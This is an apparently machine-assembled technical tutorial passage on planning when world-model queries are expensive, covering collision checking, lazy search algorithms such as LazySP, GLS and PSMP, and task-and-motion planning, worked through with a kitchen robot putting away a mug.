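# Planning with Language Models When Each World-Model Query Is Expensive

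## What a planning query is and why it can be expensive

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. A planning program tests candidate actions on a model of the world before anything moves, and accepts a sequence only when every step has passed. A test takes almost no time in a sliding-tile puzzle, where the program only has to look up whether a tile may slide. For a robot arm, the program has to compute whether the arm can physically make the movement, which can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. Large language models have learned a good deal about everyday things like doors, shelves and crockery from text, so they give planners a new source of guesses about what to test, though how much a good guess helps depends on how long a test takes.

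### States, actions and the world model

A one-armed kitchen robot might need to move a mug from the counter to a cupboard shelf when the cupboard door is shut and a box blocks the shelf. A *state* describes the parts of such a situation that matter to the task, in this case where the mug and the box are, whether the door is open, and what the gripper holds. An *action* turns one state into another, and the *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that the mug stands on the shelf.

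*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a similar task, in which a robot carries a red book from a table to a sofa. Each action has conditions that must be true before the robot can take it, and effects on the state. To pick up the book, the robot needs a free gripper and the book within reach; afterwards, the robot is holding the book and the book is no longer on the table. The planner looks for a sequence in which earlier actions create the conditions that later ones need. For the mug, the shortest such sequence has five actions: open the door, pick up the box, put the box on the counter, pick up the mug, and place the mug on the shelf. The robot has to move the box before it picks up the mug because it has only one gripper and cannot lift the box while holding the mug.

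A planner needs a way to confirm that each action would work. *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a deterministic *world model* M for this. A query is a pair (s, a), a state and an action to try in it. The response M(s, a) contains the next state s′ and, if the action is invalid, an error message e. A finished plan is a sequence of states and actions from start to goal in which M has confirmed every step. Because M is deterministic, the same query always returns the same response, so a planner can store each response and never needs to repeat a query. Roboticists now also use "world model" for neural networks that learn from images and video to predict how a scene will develop, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the planning discussed here, M is usually a hand-built simulator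 or geometric checker.

The definition does not fix how much computation a query takes. In Blocksworld, a classic test problem about restacking blocks, M compares a few facts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that in robotics a query can require a physics simulation, a geometric computation or a run of an optimiser, and that a complex problem can take a conventional planner minutes.

### From one action to thousands of collision checks

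Suppose the door is already open, the mug is in the gripper, and the query is "place the mug on the shelf". The action specifies the outcome but not how the arm should move, so the world model has to find a movement that puts the mug on the shelf before it can answer.

A *configuration* is the list of joint values that fixes where every part of the robot is. For an arm with seven joints, it is a point in a seven-dimensional space. *The Provable Virtue of Laziness in Motion Planning* (Haghtalab, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2017) divides that space into a free part and a forbidden part, where the robot would intersect an obstacle. Even a simply shaped obstacle like a cupboard has a very complicated shape in joint space, so conventional planners probe one point at a time instead of computing the forbidden region.

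Each probe is a *collision check*. The program uses the joint values to calculate where every link of the arm would be, then tests the shapes for overlap. *Collision detection or nearest-neighbor search?* (Kleinbort, Salzman and Halperin, 2016) explains that a robot with several rigid parts must be tested for collisions between each part and the obstacles and between pairs of its own parts, and that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. An arm with seven links holding a mug has eight parts, because the mug moves with the hand, and up to 28 pairs. *VAMP-MR* (Huang, Gao and Li, 2026) also keeps a list of permitted contacts, since the task requires some contact. Without such an exception, a mug resting on a shelf would register as a collision.

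Two free configurations can still have an obstacle between them. An *edge* is a short motion from one configuration to another, normally a straight line in joint space, and *edge evaluation* means checking the whole motion for collisions. In practice, the program divides the edge into small steps of size h and runs a collision check at each, so an edge of length r needs about r/h checks, rounded up.

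A *motion planner* finds a collision-free path between two configurations that may be far apart. The usual kind is sampling-based. It draws configurations at random, discards those in collision and joins near neighbours by edges, until a connected chain of collision-free edges runs from start to target. The resulting graph is called a roadmap. Haghtalab and colleagues contrast this with ordinary route-finding, where following an edge takes almost no computation and the search is the hard part. On a robot's roadmap, the planner doesn't know whether an edge is collision-free until it runs a slow check.

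One query about the mug calls a motion planner, which evaluates many edges, each requiring many collision checks. Kleinbort and colleagues published counts for several planners. In one experiment, two robots had to swap places in a three-dimensional grid. By the time the planner had 1,600 free configurations, it had evaluated about 9,500 edges using 159,000 collision checks, or roughly 17 per edge. Another planner, RRT*, ran for 80,000 iterations with two L-shaped robots and made about 405,000 edge evaluations and 4.2 million checks. These counts are high for a query because both planners search for a near-optimal path. A planner that only has to establish that the mug can reach the shelf may stop at the first path it finds. For the mug, we can assume 300 edges at 15 checks each, or 4,500 collision checks.

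Huang and colleagues timed FCL, a widely used collision-checking library, at 0.10 milliseconds for one configuration of two arms holding rods and 0.21 milliseconds for four arms. At 0.1 milliseconds per check, the mug query takes about 0.45 seconds. It can take several times that, because "on the shelf" covers many positions and the gripper can hold a mug in many ways. If one position and grip fails, the planner may have to search for a motion again with another.

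### Where the time goes

Most roboticists regard collision checking as the bottleneck. *Learning-Based Proxy Collision Detection for Robot Motion Planning Applications* (2019) reports that it takes up to 90% of computation time in sampling-based planning. Kleinbort and colleagues tested this belief and found that it holds only in some cases. The other possible bottleneck they considered was nearest-neighbour search, in which the planner finds existing configurations close to a new one.

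In their argument, N is the number of sampled configurations and m is the geometric complexity of the obstacles. A collision check takes time at most proportional to m². As samples become denser, the edges between them become shorter, so the number of checks along edges grows more slowly than N. For the planners analysed, total collision-checking time therefore grows no faster than m²N. Each neighbour lookup in a search tree takes time proportional to log N, so N lookups take time at least proportional to N log N. The ratio of lookup time to collision-checking time is then at least proportional to log N / m², which rises without limit as N grows. In experiments, lookups took up to twice as long as collision checks on scenarios from a standard planning library, and up to 45 times as long in artificial high-dimensional spaces.

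For the mug, m is large because the cupboard is cluttered, and N is small because the planner may stop at its first path. Collision checking should therefore dominate the running time. The result matters more for planners built to avoid collision checks, because Kleinbort and colleagues found that these planners shift the work to neighbour lookups, which offsets some of the saving.

### How long conventional planners take

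*Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning* (Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) measured two conventional set-ups as baselines for its faster planner. They were MoveIt, the standard motion-planning software for the Robot Operating System, and PyBullet, a physics simulator, driven from Python. Both used the Open Motion Planning Library (OMPL) to run RRT-Connect, an algorithm that grows one tree of motions from the start and another from the target until they meet. The tests were run on a fast desktop computer, with problems ranging from picking objects off a table to reaching into shelves, boxes and cages. Times are in milliseconds.

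| Robot | Software | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda, 7 joints | MoveIt | 16.6 | 23.5 | 63.1 |
| Panda, 7 joints | PyBullet/OMPL | 21.2 | 58.5 | 224 |
| Fetch, 8 joints | MoveIt | 244 | 789 | 3,108 |
| Fetch, 8 joints | PyBullet/OMPL | 461 | 3,036 | 10,358 |
| Baxter, 14 joints in two arms | MoveIt | 362 | 669 | 2,267 |
| Baxter, 14 joints in two arms | PyBullet/OMPL | 1,500 | 4,309 | 13,101 |

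The median times in the table differ by a factor of about ninety, so there is no single typical time for a motion-planning query, even among conventional tools. The Panda's 16.6 milliseconds is probably enough for no more than a few hundred FCL checks. An estimate of thousands of collision checks per query is reasonable for harder problems and bigger robots, but too high for the typical case of one arm at a table.

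In each row, the mean is well above the median because a minority of hard problems takes up much of the time. A planner that needs several answers is more likely to encounter one of these slow problems. If the five queries behind the mug plan were independent draws from one row, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one was among the slowest 5%.

The table leaves out the time spent smoothing and shortening a path after planning. For the Panda with MoveIt, this took another 47 milliseconds on average, longer than the planning itself. A robot about to move needs that step, but a planner that only checks whether an action is possible can skip it. The figures are also from 2023 and cover conventional software. Vectorised and GPU planners have since made many such queries far faster.

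### Why a failed query can cost more than a successful one

Every set-up in the table solved at least 99% of its problems within a five-minute limit, so the times are for queries whose answer is yes. A planner searching for a way to put the mug away will also query actions that cannot work, and the time those queries take is determined differently.

A single edge takes less time to check when it is in collision, because the program can stop at the first collision it finds. Huang and colleagues found that FCL took 3.9 to 4.8 milliseconds to check a random motion in two fairly open settings. In a third, where the arms stood among bins and most random motions hit something, it took 0.93 milliseconds, even though checking a single configuration took longer there.

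The reverse is true for a whole motion-planning query, where one free path is enough for a yes, but a no requires ruling out every path. Sampling-based planners are *probabilistically complete*, which means that if a path exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the planner keeps running. If no path exists, they can run forever. In practice they run until a timeout, and Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025), in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, stress that a timeout does not guarantee that the motion is impossible.

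In the kitchen example, the time needed to reject an action depends on why it fails. If the world model lists "door open" as a condition of placing the mug, it can reject the action behind a shut door without any geometry. If the box already occupies the chosen spot, a single collision check on the final configuration is enough. The query takes longest when the chosen spot is a gap behind the box. Suppose the mug would fit there, and the forearm would fit in the space above the box, but the mug is too tall to pass through that space. The starting and final configurations are both collision-free, but no path joins them, so the planner keeps sampling until its time runs out.

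A failed query then takes the full time limit. Five minutes is as long as 18,000 median queries for the Panda with MoveIt, which is too long inside a larger search, but a short limit turns slow successes into false errors. For Baxter with PyBullet, a limit at the 95th percentile would misreport one feasible query in twenty, and each infeasible query would still take nearly nine times the median. A time limit also makes it harder to assume that M is deterministic, because a planner that uses random samples can solve a problem on one run and time out on the next. Thomason and colleagues removed that source of variation by drawing their samples from a fixed sequence, but a timeout can still misreport a feasible query.

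Infeasible motion planning queries are an old difficulty for systems that choose actions and motions together. Hauser and Latombe (2009) addressed them in *Integrating task and PRM motion planning: Dealing with many infeasible motion planning queries* (PRM stands for probabilistic roadmap). One remedy would be to prove that no path exists. Thomas and colleagues divide joint space into a grid, assume at first that every cell is free, and then sample collisions to mark cells as blocked until the blocked cells separate start from target. This saves time because they don't have to fill in the whole grid, a process that took 58 minutes for one robot with four joints. They report demonstrations with up to seven joints.

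Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, trace the boundary of the forbidden region on a GPU. At a chosen resolution, they certify infeasibility within seconds for four joints and in under four minutes for five. Their method also identifies the obstacles responsible. For the mug, the planner could then report "the box is in the way" instead of "timed out", which is far more useful for choosing the next action. But four minutes is a long time to wait for one answer, and they still describe reliable certificates for high-dimensional spaces as an open problem. A time limit therefore remains the practical choice for a seven-joint arm in the middle of a search.

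### The cost equation

Suppose a successful mug query takes 0.45 seconds, as estimated above, and the time limit is 5 seconds. A planner that goes straight to the five-action plan spends about 2.3 seconds on queries. One that makes twenty queries, ten of which are infeasible and run until the time limit, spends 54.5 seconds. Avoiding the ten infeasible queries would save 50 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the ten feasible ones. A count of queries doesn't reflect that difference, so the time per query has to be averaged over the successes and failures that a given planner encounters.

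With that understood, the time to find a plan is:

**total time = (queries × cost per query) + (language-model calls × cost per call) + search overhead**

Search overhead is the remaining work, such as maintaining the search tree and choosing what to expand next. What counts as overhead depends on what counts as one query. For example, the motion planner's neighbour lookups are part of the time per query if a query is one action in one state, as for Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, but they are overhead if a query is one edge evaluation, as for Haghtalab and colleagues. Under either definition, with overhead unchanged, an extra language-model call shortens planning only if it takes less time than the queries it removes.

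## How lazy search saves collision checks

A planner can lower the first term of the cost equation by making fewer queries. In motion planning, the main way to do this is *lazy search*, which assumes that unchecked motions are collision-free and checks only those on a promising path. *Path Planning Using Lazy PRM* (Bohlin and Kavraki, 2000) introduced the idea for probabilistic roadmaps. Its planner builds a roadmap without testing it and initially assumes that every configuration and edge is collision-free. For this family of planners, one query is one edge evaluation.

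### LazySP

The planner can calculate the length of a roadmap edge almost instantly, but checking the edge for collisions is slow. Dellin and Srinivasa (2016) note in *A Unifying Formalism for Shortest Path Problems with Expensive Edge Evaluations* that finding a path can take several seconds, even though roadmaps often have fewer than 100,000 vertices (configurations), which is small for a graph search.

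Their algorithm, LazySP (for Lazy Shortest Path), has four steps:

1. Treat every unchecked edge as free and find the shortest path from start to goal.
2. If every edge on that path has already passed its check, return the path.
3. Otherwise, choose an unchecked edge on the path and check it.
4. If the edge is in collision, delete it from the graph. Go back to step 1.

If step 1 finds no path, the roadmap contains no collision-free route, though a denser roadmap might. Otherwise LazySP returns the shortest collision-free path in the roadmap. A check can never make an edge shorter than the planner assumed, so once every edge on the current shortest path has passed, no other path can be shorter.

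The rule used in step 3 is the *edge selector*. A forward selector takes the unchecked edge nearest the start, and a backward selector takes the one nearest the goal. Others alternate between the two ends, or bisect the path by taking the edge farthest from any edge already checked. LazySP finds a shortest path with any of these selectors, but some may need more checks than others.

Suppose the gripper holds the mug at configuration S and has to move it to G on the shelf, and there is now room to go around the box. The roadmap has three routes: over the box through A, around its side through B, and a wide detour through C. The edge lengths are S–A 1, A–G 1, S–B 1, B–G 2, S–C 2 and C–G 2. Edge A–G is blocked because the mug is too tall to pass over the box.

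| Planner | Edges checked, in order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Eager uniform-cost search | S–A, S–B, S–C, A–G (blocked), B–G, C–G | 6 |
| LazySP, forward | S–A, A–G (blocked), S–B, B–G | 4 |
| LazySP, backward | A–G (blocked), B–G, S–B | 3 |

Uniform-cost search expands the vertex nearest the start first and checks every edge leading out of it. It checks both edges of the detour through C because C is 2 from the start and the goal is 3. LazySP checks neither edge. It starts with S–A–G, which has length 2, finds the blocked edge, and moves on to S–B–G, which has length 3 and no blocked edges.

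Any algorithm needs at least three checks to guarantee the shortest path here, because it must confirm both edges of S–B–G and rule out S–A–G by checking its only blocked edge, A–G. The backward selector does better than the forward one because the obstacle is near the goal. If S–A were blocked instead of A–G, the forward selector would need three checks and the backward selector four. A planner that accepts any collision-free path could stop after two checks if it tried S–B and B–G first.

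### Why a perfect heuristic still leaves many queries

The most common way to speed up an eager search is to give it a *heuristic*, an estimate of the distance from each state to the goal. A* is the standard algorithm that uses one. But even with a perfect heuristic, A* can make many more queries than a lazy planner. The same can happen when each query is about one action in one state, as in the mug task.

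Let ξ be the best plan, |ξ| its number of steps, and k the number of actions available in each state. With a perfect heuristic and no ties, A* expands only the states along ξ. But the heuristic scores states, and A* has to query the world model to learn which state an action leads to, so it tries all k actions at each expansion and makes about k|ξ| queries. A lazy planner with a correct internal model of what actions do can write down ξ at once and query the world model only to confirm each step, which takes |ξ| queries. For the five-action mug plan with ten actions available in each state, A* would make 50 queries and the lazy planner 5.

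Work on roadmaps supports this account of the source of the factor k. Mandalika, Salzman and Srinivasa (2018), in *Lazy Receding Horizon A\* for Efficient Path Planning in Graphs*, point out that A\* evaluates an edge for every vertex it places in its queue, including vertices it never expands. Dellin and Srinivasa prove that LazySP evaluates the same edges in the same order as a variant of A\* if its selector checks all the edges leaving the first uncertain vertex on the path.

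The comparison's most important assumption is that the lazy planner can predict the effects of actions, while A* has only distances. If A* could make the same predictions, it could postpone its checks and the factor k would disappear. Roadmap planners can make these predictions because the roadmap specifies where each edge leads. *Lazy Weighted A\** therefore checks an edge only when the vertex at its far end reaches the front of the queue.

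The argument also assumes that A* tries every action and that all queries take equally long. A planner that tries only three promising actions in each state would make about 3|ξ| queries, provided the right action is always among the three. Queries rarely take equally long when some are infeasible.

A lazy planner can save queries even with an imperfect model. If it proposes n plans of |ξ| steps before one succeeds, it makes at most n|ξ| queries, which is fewer than k|ξ| as long as n is less than k. Lazy search over plan skeletons (sequences of high-level actions without their grasps and paths) relies on this reasoning, as does Boomerang, a planner by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues in which a language model writes whole plans.

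### How close LazySP comes to the fewest checks

Haghtalab and colleagues studied how many edges any correct algorithm has to check. In their model, the algorithm knows the graph but not which edges are free, and each query reveals whether one edge is free. A correct algorithm must always return the shortest collision-free path or establish that there is none.

Their first theorem is that for any graph, any fixed set of free edges and any correct algorithm, some edge selector lets LazySP finish with no more queries than that algorithm. The proof generalises the reasoning about the three checks above. Every correct algorithm has to confirm all the edges of the shortest free path and find at least one blocked edge on each shorter path. A selector that checks the smallest set of edges meeting these requirements can always pick its next edge from the current shortest path. But this selector would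 have to know in advance which edges are blocked. Even with that knowledge, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on large graphs.

When the free edges are random, LazySP does not always minimise the expected number of queries. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a graph on which it fails to do so with every possible selector, assuming each edge is free with probability p, independently of the others.

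The graph has four main points, s, a, b and t, and each edge is open with probability p = 0.99. Three bundles of edges connect s to a, a to b, and b to t. Each consists of 10,000 parallel chains of about 1,600 edges. A chain that long almost always contains a blocked edge, so the whole bundle is closed with probability at least 0.999, and proving that it is closed takes about a million queries. Two other bundles, from s to b and from a to t, are three times as long. Each is open with probability about 0.62, and checking whether it is open takes at most 10,000 queries.

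LazySP must start with the barriers because the shortest path runs through all three. A better algorithm checks the two long bundles first. If the bundle from a to t is open and the bundle from s to b is closed, every remaining route leaves s through the barrier to a, so closing that barrier proves that no route exists. LazySP doesn't have this information, and at least half the time it closes a different barrier first. The proof shows that the better algorithm saves at least about 69,000 queries on average. That is small compared with the million queries each barrier takes, but it shows that an edge off the shortest path can be worth checking for the information it provides.

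The positive result applies to *connective* selectors, which always choose an edge between two groups of vertices that the confirmed edges have not yet joined. The forward and backward selectors qualify if LazySP breaks ties in favour of paths with more confirmed edges, but the bisection selector does not. For a graph with n vertices and any δ greater than zero, LazySP with a connective selector finishes, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

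**(1/p) × max{2n, 8 ln(1/δ)} queries.**

This is O((n + ln(1/δ))/p). Each query finds a free edge with probability p, and every free edge the planner finds joins two groups of vertices, so n − 1 such edges connect all the vertices, including the start and the goal. If edges have different probabilities, p can be the lowest of them.

Haghtalab and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For every p and every n above 15, there is a graph on which any correct algorithm has at most a 10% chance of finishing within (n − 1)/(2p) queries. So in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on LazySP by more than a constant factor. The proof uses graphs with many parallel edges between the same two vertices, which ordinary roadmaps don't have. For ordinary graphs, they prove only a weaker lower bound, proportional to n/ln n when p is constant. They conjecture that the upper bound holds for every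 selector with suitable tie-breaking.

These bounds are a poor guide to how many checks a typical problem needs. Mandalika, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Lazy Search for Robot Motion Planning*, tested LazySP on two-dimensional roadmaps with 2,000 vertices, for which the upper bound is at least 4,000 queries. With the forward selector, LazySP checked a median of 175 to 531 edges, depending on the type of obstacles. Real obstacles also block neighbouring edges together, so the assumption that edges are blocked independently doesn't hold.

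### The cost of searching again

LazySP keeps a tree of shortest paths from the start, built on the assumption that unchecked edges are collision-free. When an edge turns out to be blocked, every vertex reached through it needs a new route. Assigning a vertex a new parent in the tree is called *rewiring*. A blocked edge near the start can force the planner to rewire thousands of vertices, many of which will never be on a path it checks. This extra graph search offsets some of the saving in collision checks, as do the neighbour lookups that Kleinbort and colleagues measured.

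Lazy Receding-Horizon A*, or LRA*, limits this work by looking only a fixed number of unchecked edges ahead, called the *lookahead*, α. The planner extends its tree α edges beyond the part it has confirmed and estimates the remaining distance with a heuristic. It then picks the most promising path in the tree and checks the first unchecked edge on it. If the edge is free, the planner extends the tree further. If it is blocked, the planner rewires only vertices within the lookahead. A lookahead of 1 gives Lazy Weighted A*, and an unlimited lookahead gives LazySP.

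Mandalika and colleagues prove that the edges LRA* checks with a larger lookahead α are a subset of those it checks with a smaller one. With unlimited lookahead, LRA* checks the fewest edges of any algorithm that grows a shortest-path tree from the start. But their bound on its running time contains the factor d^α, where d is the largest number of edges at any vertex, so the search work can grow exponentially with the lookahead.

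Across a range of lookaheads, an intermediate value gave the shortest total planning time on random two- and four-dimensional problems and on a seven-joint arm reaching into a bookshelf. The arm's roadmap had 30,000 vertices. The best value varied little between similar environments, so it could be tuned in advance for a robot that works in one kitchen. The advantage over LazySP shrank as the number of dimensions rose. The reported explanation is that checking an edge takes longer for a more complex robot.

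A fixed lookahead treats all parts of the roadmap alike. Generalized Lazy Search (GLS), which Mandalika, Choudhury and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the planner decide during the search when to stop and check edges for collisions. It has two adjustable parts, an event that interrupts the search and a selector that picks the edge to check. LazySP is the special case in which the event is reaching the goal.

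Some of LazySP's rewiring is unnecessary. Mandalika and colleagues describe an event that interrupts the search whenever the search gets closer to the goal than any edge checked so far. If GLS uses this event with a forward selector, and its heuristic is the exact distance on the unchecked graph, it checks exactly the same edges as LazySP but rewires fewer vertices.

Further savings require some extra checks. If past experience provides a probability that each edge is free, the planner can multiply these probabilities along a path and stop extending it once the product falls to a threshold θ. For expected planning time, they derive the upper bound

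**K × [c_e/(1 − θ) + c_r × b × log θ / log p_max].**

Here K is the number of shorter paths that are blocked, c_e the time to evaluate an edge, c_r the time to rewire a vertex, b the largest number of branches at a vertex, and p_max the highest probability that any edge is free. The derivation assumes that the selector can find a blocked edge on any path that has one. The first term rises as θ approaches 1, because the planner interrupts the search too readily and checks edges that are free. The second rises as θ approaches 0, because the planner extends its tree far beyond edges that are probably blocked. The best threshold therefore depends on the ratio c_e/c_r. The longer an edge evaluation takes relative to rewiring a vertex, the lower the threshold should be and the lazier the planner.

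On the arm problems, checking an edge took 0.335 milliseconds on average and rewiring a vertex took 0.011, about a thirtieth as long. With those times, a search that rewires enough vertices can spend longer rewiring than checking. In two-dimensional mazes, LazySP checked a median of 308 edges and rewired 37,750 vertices, while GLS checked 353 edges and rewired 3,213. At the arm's speeds, GLS's 45 extra checks would take 15 milliseconds and the avoided rewiring would save about 380. In a forest of scattered obstacles, GLS made nine more checks and about 1,600 fewer rewirings, which would save about 15 milliseconds overall.

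The same paper gives mean planning times for three harder problems, each tested 100 times. One involves moving a piano-shaped object through an apartment, and the other two use a seven-joint arm in a cluttered kitchen. Times are in seconds, with the time spent on edge evaluation in brackets.

| Problem | LazySP | LRA* | GLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano in an apartment | 1.25 (0.10) | 1.13 (0.49) | 1.00 (0.17) |
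| Arm, task 1 | 1.53 (0.29) | 1.81 (1.19) | 1.17 (0.38) |
| Arm, task 2 | 2.02 (0.23) | 2.77 (1.83) | 1.64 (0.42) |

LazySP spent the least time on edge evaluation in all three problems, but evaluation made up only 8% to 19% of its total time, so reducing collision checks further would have gained little. GLS spent more time on checks than LazySP but finished 19% to 24% sooner. LRA* was slower than LazySP on both arm tasks, even though the earlier experiments had favoured an intermediate lookahead for an arm. It used the lookahead recommended in the 2018 paper, so a lookahead that works well on one set of problems may not work well on another.

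A robot that plans repeatedly in the same kitchen can also reuse its search tree when something moves. Older replanning algorithms repair only the affected part of the tree, but they evaluate many edges to do so. *Lazy Incremental Search for Efficient Replanning with Bounded Suboptimality Guarantees* (Lim, Ghanei and colleagues, 2022) combines this kind of repair with GLS, so the planner evaluates edges only on the current shortest path. A bounded version saves more work by accepting a path that may be longer than the shortest one, up to a factor the user chooses.

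### Learning which edges to check

LazySP treats all unchecked edges as equally likely to be free, but a robot that has worked in many kitchens could use that experience to do better. The simplest way is the *FailFast* selector, which checks the edge most likely to be blocked first. Suppose a path has two edges, one free with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. Starting with the doubtful edge takes 1.5 checks on average, because half the time it is blocked and the other edge doesn't need checking. Starting with the safer edge takes 1.9. Mandalika and colleagues prove that the FailFast order minimises the expected number of checks needed to rule out a single path when edges are independent.

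FailFast works on one path at a time. Finding a blocked edge that lies on many short paths is more useful than finding one that lies on a single path, because it eliminates all of those paths. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of moving a piano through a house, where it makes sense to check the doors first, and the narrow doors before the wide ones.

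They formulate edge selection as a sequence of decisions in which the state records whether each edge is free, blocked or unchecked. With |E| edges there are 3^|E| states, so a graph with eight edges already has 6,561, and solving the problem exactly is out of the question for a real roadmap. Their method, STROLL, instead trains a selector to imitate an oracle that knows which edges are blocked. Training repeats four steps:

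1. Take a stored environment in which the status of every edge is known.
2. Run LazySP on it, using a mixture of the current selector and a guide, such as the oracle itself.
3. At each step, record which edge the oracle would have checked.
4. Add these choices to the training data and retrain the selector.

The ideal oracle would find the smallest set of blocked edges that eliminates every shorter path. Finding that set is too slow, so STROLL approximates the oracle by choosing the blocked edge on the current path whose removal would lengthen the shortest path the most. The trained selector has no data on which edges are blocked. It scores each edge by a weighted sum of six features, including the estimated probability that the edge is blocked, its position on the path, and how much longer the shortest path would be without it.

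The results on 200 unseen environments per dataset were mixed. The table gives the median number of edges checked.

| Dataset | Backward | Alternate | FailFast | STROLL | Approximate oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate (2D) | 74 | 75 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| Baffle (2D) | 244 | 311 | 232 | 205 | 219 |
| Two walls (2D) | 199 | 138 | 178 | 177 | 107 |
| Arm in clutter, set 1 | 38 | 44 | 92 | 50 | 35.5 |
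| Arm in clutter, set 2 | 32 | 41 | 85 | 47 | 34 |

STROLL did best where obstacles followed a strong pattern, as in the gate and baffle datasets. On both arm datasets, the backward selector needed fewer checks than STROLL, without any training. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to obstacles concentrated near the goal, as in the mug example, and to a training set too small to give accurate probabilities for a graph with 33,286 edges. FailFast relies on those probabilities alone and needed more than twice as many checks as the backward selector. A hand-written rule that multiplied the probability of a blockage by the resulting increase in path length needed only about 37 checks on each arm dataset.

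In a 2021 extended version of the paper, also called *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search*, Bhardwaj, Choudhury and colleagues show that FailFast is the optimal selector if edges are independent and no two paths share an edge. Real roadmaps meet neither condition. In general, finding the policy with the fewest expected checks is NP-hard, but they describe a policy that is provably close to optimal. It groups the possible environments by their shortest free path, then checks the edge that best separates the groups. That edge may lie off the current shortest path, as in Haghtalab and colleagues' counterexample. However, the policy has to list every possible path, so it doesn't scale to large roadmaps.

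### Sampling a possible world

All these selectors still work through candidate paths from shortest to longest. If the roadmap contains hundreds of short blocked paths, LazySP has to eliminate every one before it returns a path, even when a slightly longer path is almost certainly free. *Posterior Sampling for Anytime Motion Planning on Graphs with Expensive-to-Evaluate Edges* (Hou, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents Posterior Sampling for Motion Planning (PSMP), an algorithm that uses experience to choose the path itself. PSMP is meant for robots that need a usable path quickly and can improve it if time allows.

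A *world* in this method is a complete assignment of free or blocked to every edge. The planner starts with a prior probability distribution over worlds. After some checks, the *posterior* is the same distribution updated to agree with the results. PSMP repeats these steps:

1. Draw one world at random from the posterior.
2. Find the shortest path in that world.
3. Check the path's edges in the real environment, starting with the one most likely to be blocked, until one fails or all pass.
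4. If all pass and the path is shorter than the best so far, keep it as the new best.
5. Update the posterior with the results.

In the mug example, suppose A–G was blocked in 80% of similar kitchens and the other edges were always free. LazySP still starts with S–A–G. PSMP first draws a possible world. In 80% of draws, A–G is blocked, so PSMP proposes S–B–G, which passes after two checks. In the other 20%, it proposes S–A–G, finds the blocked edge on the first check and needs two more checks for S–B–G. On average, it finds a usable path after 2.2 checks, compared with three or four for LazySP. PSMP still has to check A–G to confirm that S–B–G is the shortest path. It will eventually do so, because A–G is free in one draw in five.

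A path that is probably free comes up often in the random draws, so the planner soon has something to use. A shorter but riskier path comes up in proportion to the probability that it is the best one, so the planner keeps looking for improvements. Hou and colleagues show that other lazy planners fit the same loop with a different first step. LazySP always picks the most optimistic world consistent with its checks, while a planner called MaxProb ignores length and proposes the path most likely to be free. PSMP also has a regret bound, which limits the excess length of its paths over time but not the number of checks.

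The method needs a posterior it can sample from, and Hou and colleagues tried two. One stores a set of worlds, discards those that contradict the checks so far, and samples from the rest. A single check can reveal the status of distant edges, but this approach assumes that the real environment is one of the stored worlds. The other uses the nearest configuration already checked to estimate whether a new one is free. It works in unfamiliar environments, but each check provides information only about its immediate surroundings.

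In the two-dimensional problems with scattered obstacles, PSMP with stored worlds found its first path with fewer collision checks than any other planner tested, then improved it quickly. PSMP did less well with the nearest-neighbour posterior, especially in mazes, where few paths are free and exploring alternatives is mostly wasted effort. On problems with a seven-joint arm, PSMP was also compared with RRT-Connect followed by path shortening, a common combination in practice. RRT-Connect found a path sooner than LazySP, but it needed more collision checks than PSMP with stored worlds and its paths were longer.

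## How task and motion planning turns one action into many geometric checks

A lazy motion planner looks for a path between two given configurations. When a robot puts away a mug, it is given only the first configuration. Before a motion planner can start, the robot has to decide which objects to move and in what order, how to grip each one, and where to put it down. *Task and motion planning* (TAMP) makes these decisions and plans the motions together.

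*Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why a planner can't make the choices separately. A robot has to put a pot on a burner, and a planner that ignores geometry proposes to pick up the pot and place it there. If a kettle is on the burner, no grasp or path will make that plan work. The robot has to move the kettle first, so the geometry changes the sequence of actions. The box on the cupboard shelf causes the same problem in the mug task.

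### Actions with continuous parameters

Besides preconditions and effects, TAMP actions have continuous parameters and geometric constraints that they must satisfy. *Differentiable GPU-Parallelized Task and Motion Planning* (Shen, Garrett and colleagues, 2024) defines picking up an object with four parameters: the object o, its pose p (position and orientation), the grasp g (how the hand sits on the object) and the arm's configuration q.

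- **Preconditions:** the gripper is empty, the arm is at q and the object is at p.
- **Effects:** the robot holds o with grasp g, the gripper is no longer empty and the object is no longer at p.
- **Constraints:** g is a valid grasp for o, an arm at q puts the hand where g requires it, and the held object does not collide with anything.

A *plan skeleton* is a sequence of such actions whose continuous values are still open. With the cupboard door already open, the shortest skeleton for the mug has four steps:

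1. Move the empty gripper from q₀ to q₁ along path τ₁.
2. Pick up the mug at p₀ with grasp g and the arm at q₁.
3. Carry the mug from q₁ to q₂ along path τ₂.
4. Place the mug at p₁ on the shelf with the arm at q₂.

The planner knows q₀ and p₀, which leaves six unknowns: g, p₁, q₁, q₂, τ₁ and τ₂. *Refinement* is the attempt to find values for all six that satisfy every constraint. The steps depend on each other because they share parameters. The robot uses the same grasp to lift the mug and to set it down, so a grasp from above may work on the counter but leave no room for the hand under the next shelf.

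### One full cycle with the mug

Refinement usually starts with the values that are quickest to find. The planner picks a grasp g and a position p₁ on the shelf, then looks for configurations q₁ and q₂ that put the hand in the right place at each end of the motion.

Finding a configuration from a hand position is called *inverse kinematics*. Holding the mug in a particular way fixes the hand's position in three directions and its rotation about three axes. These six conditions leave a seven-joint arm with a one-dimensional set of solutions in a seven-dimensional space, so a random configuration has zero probability of being a solution. The planner therefore needs a solver that calculates solutions directly or reports that the arm can't reach.

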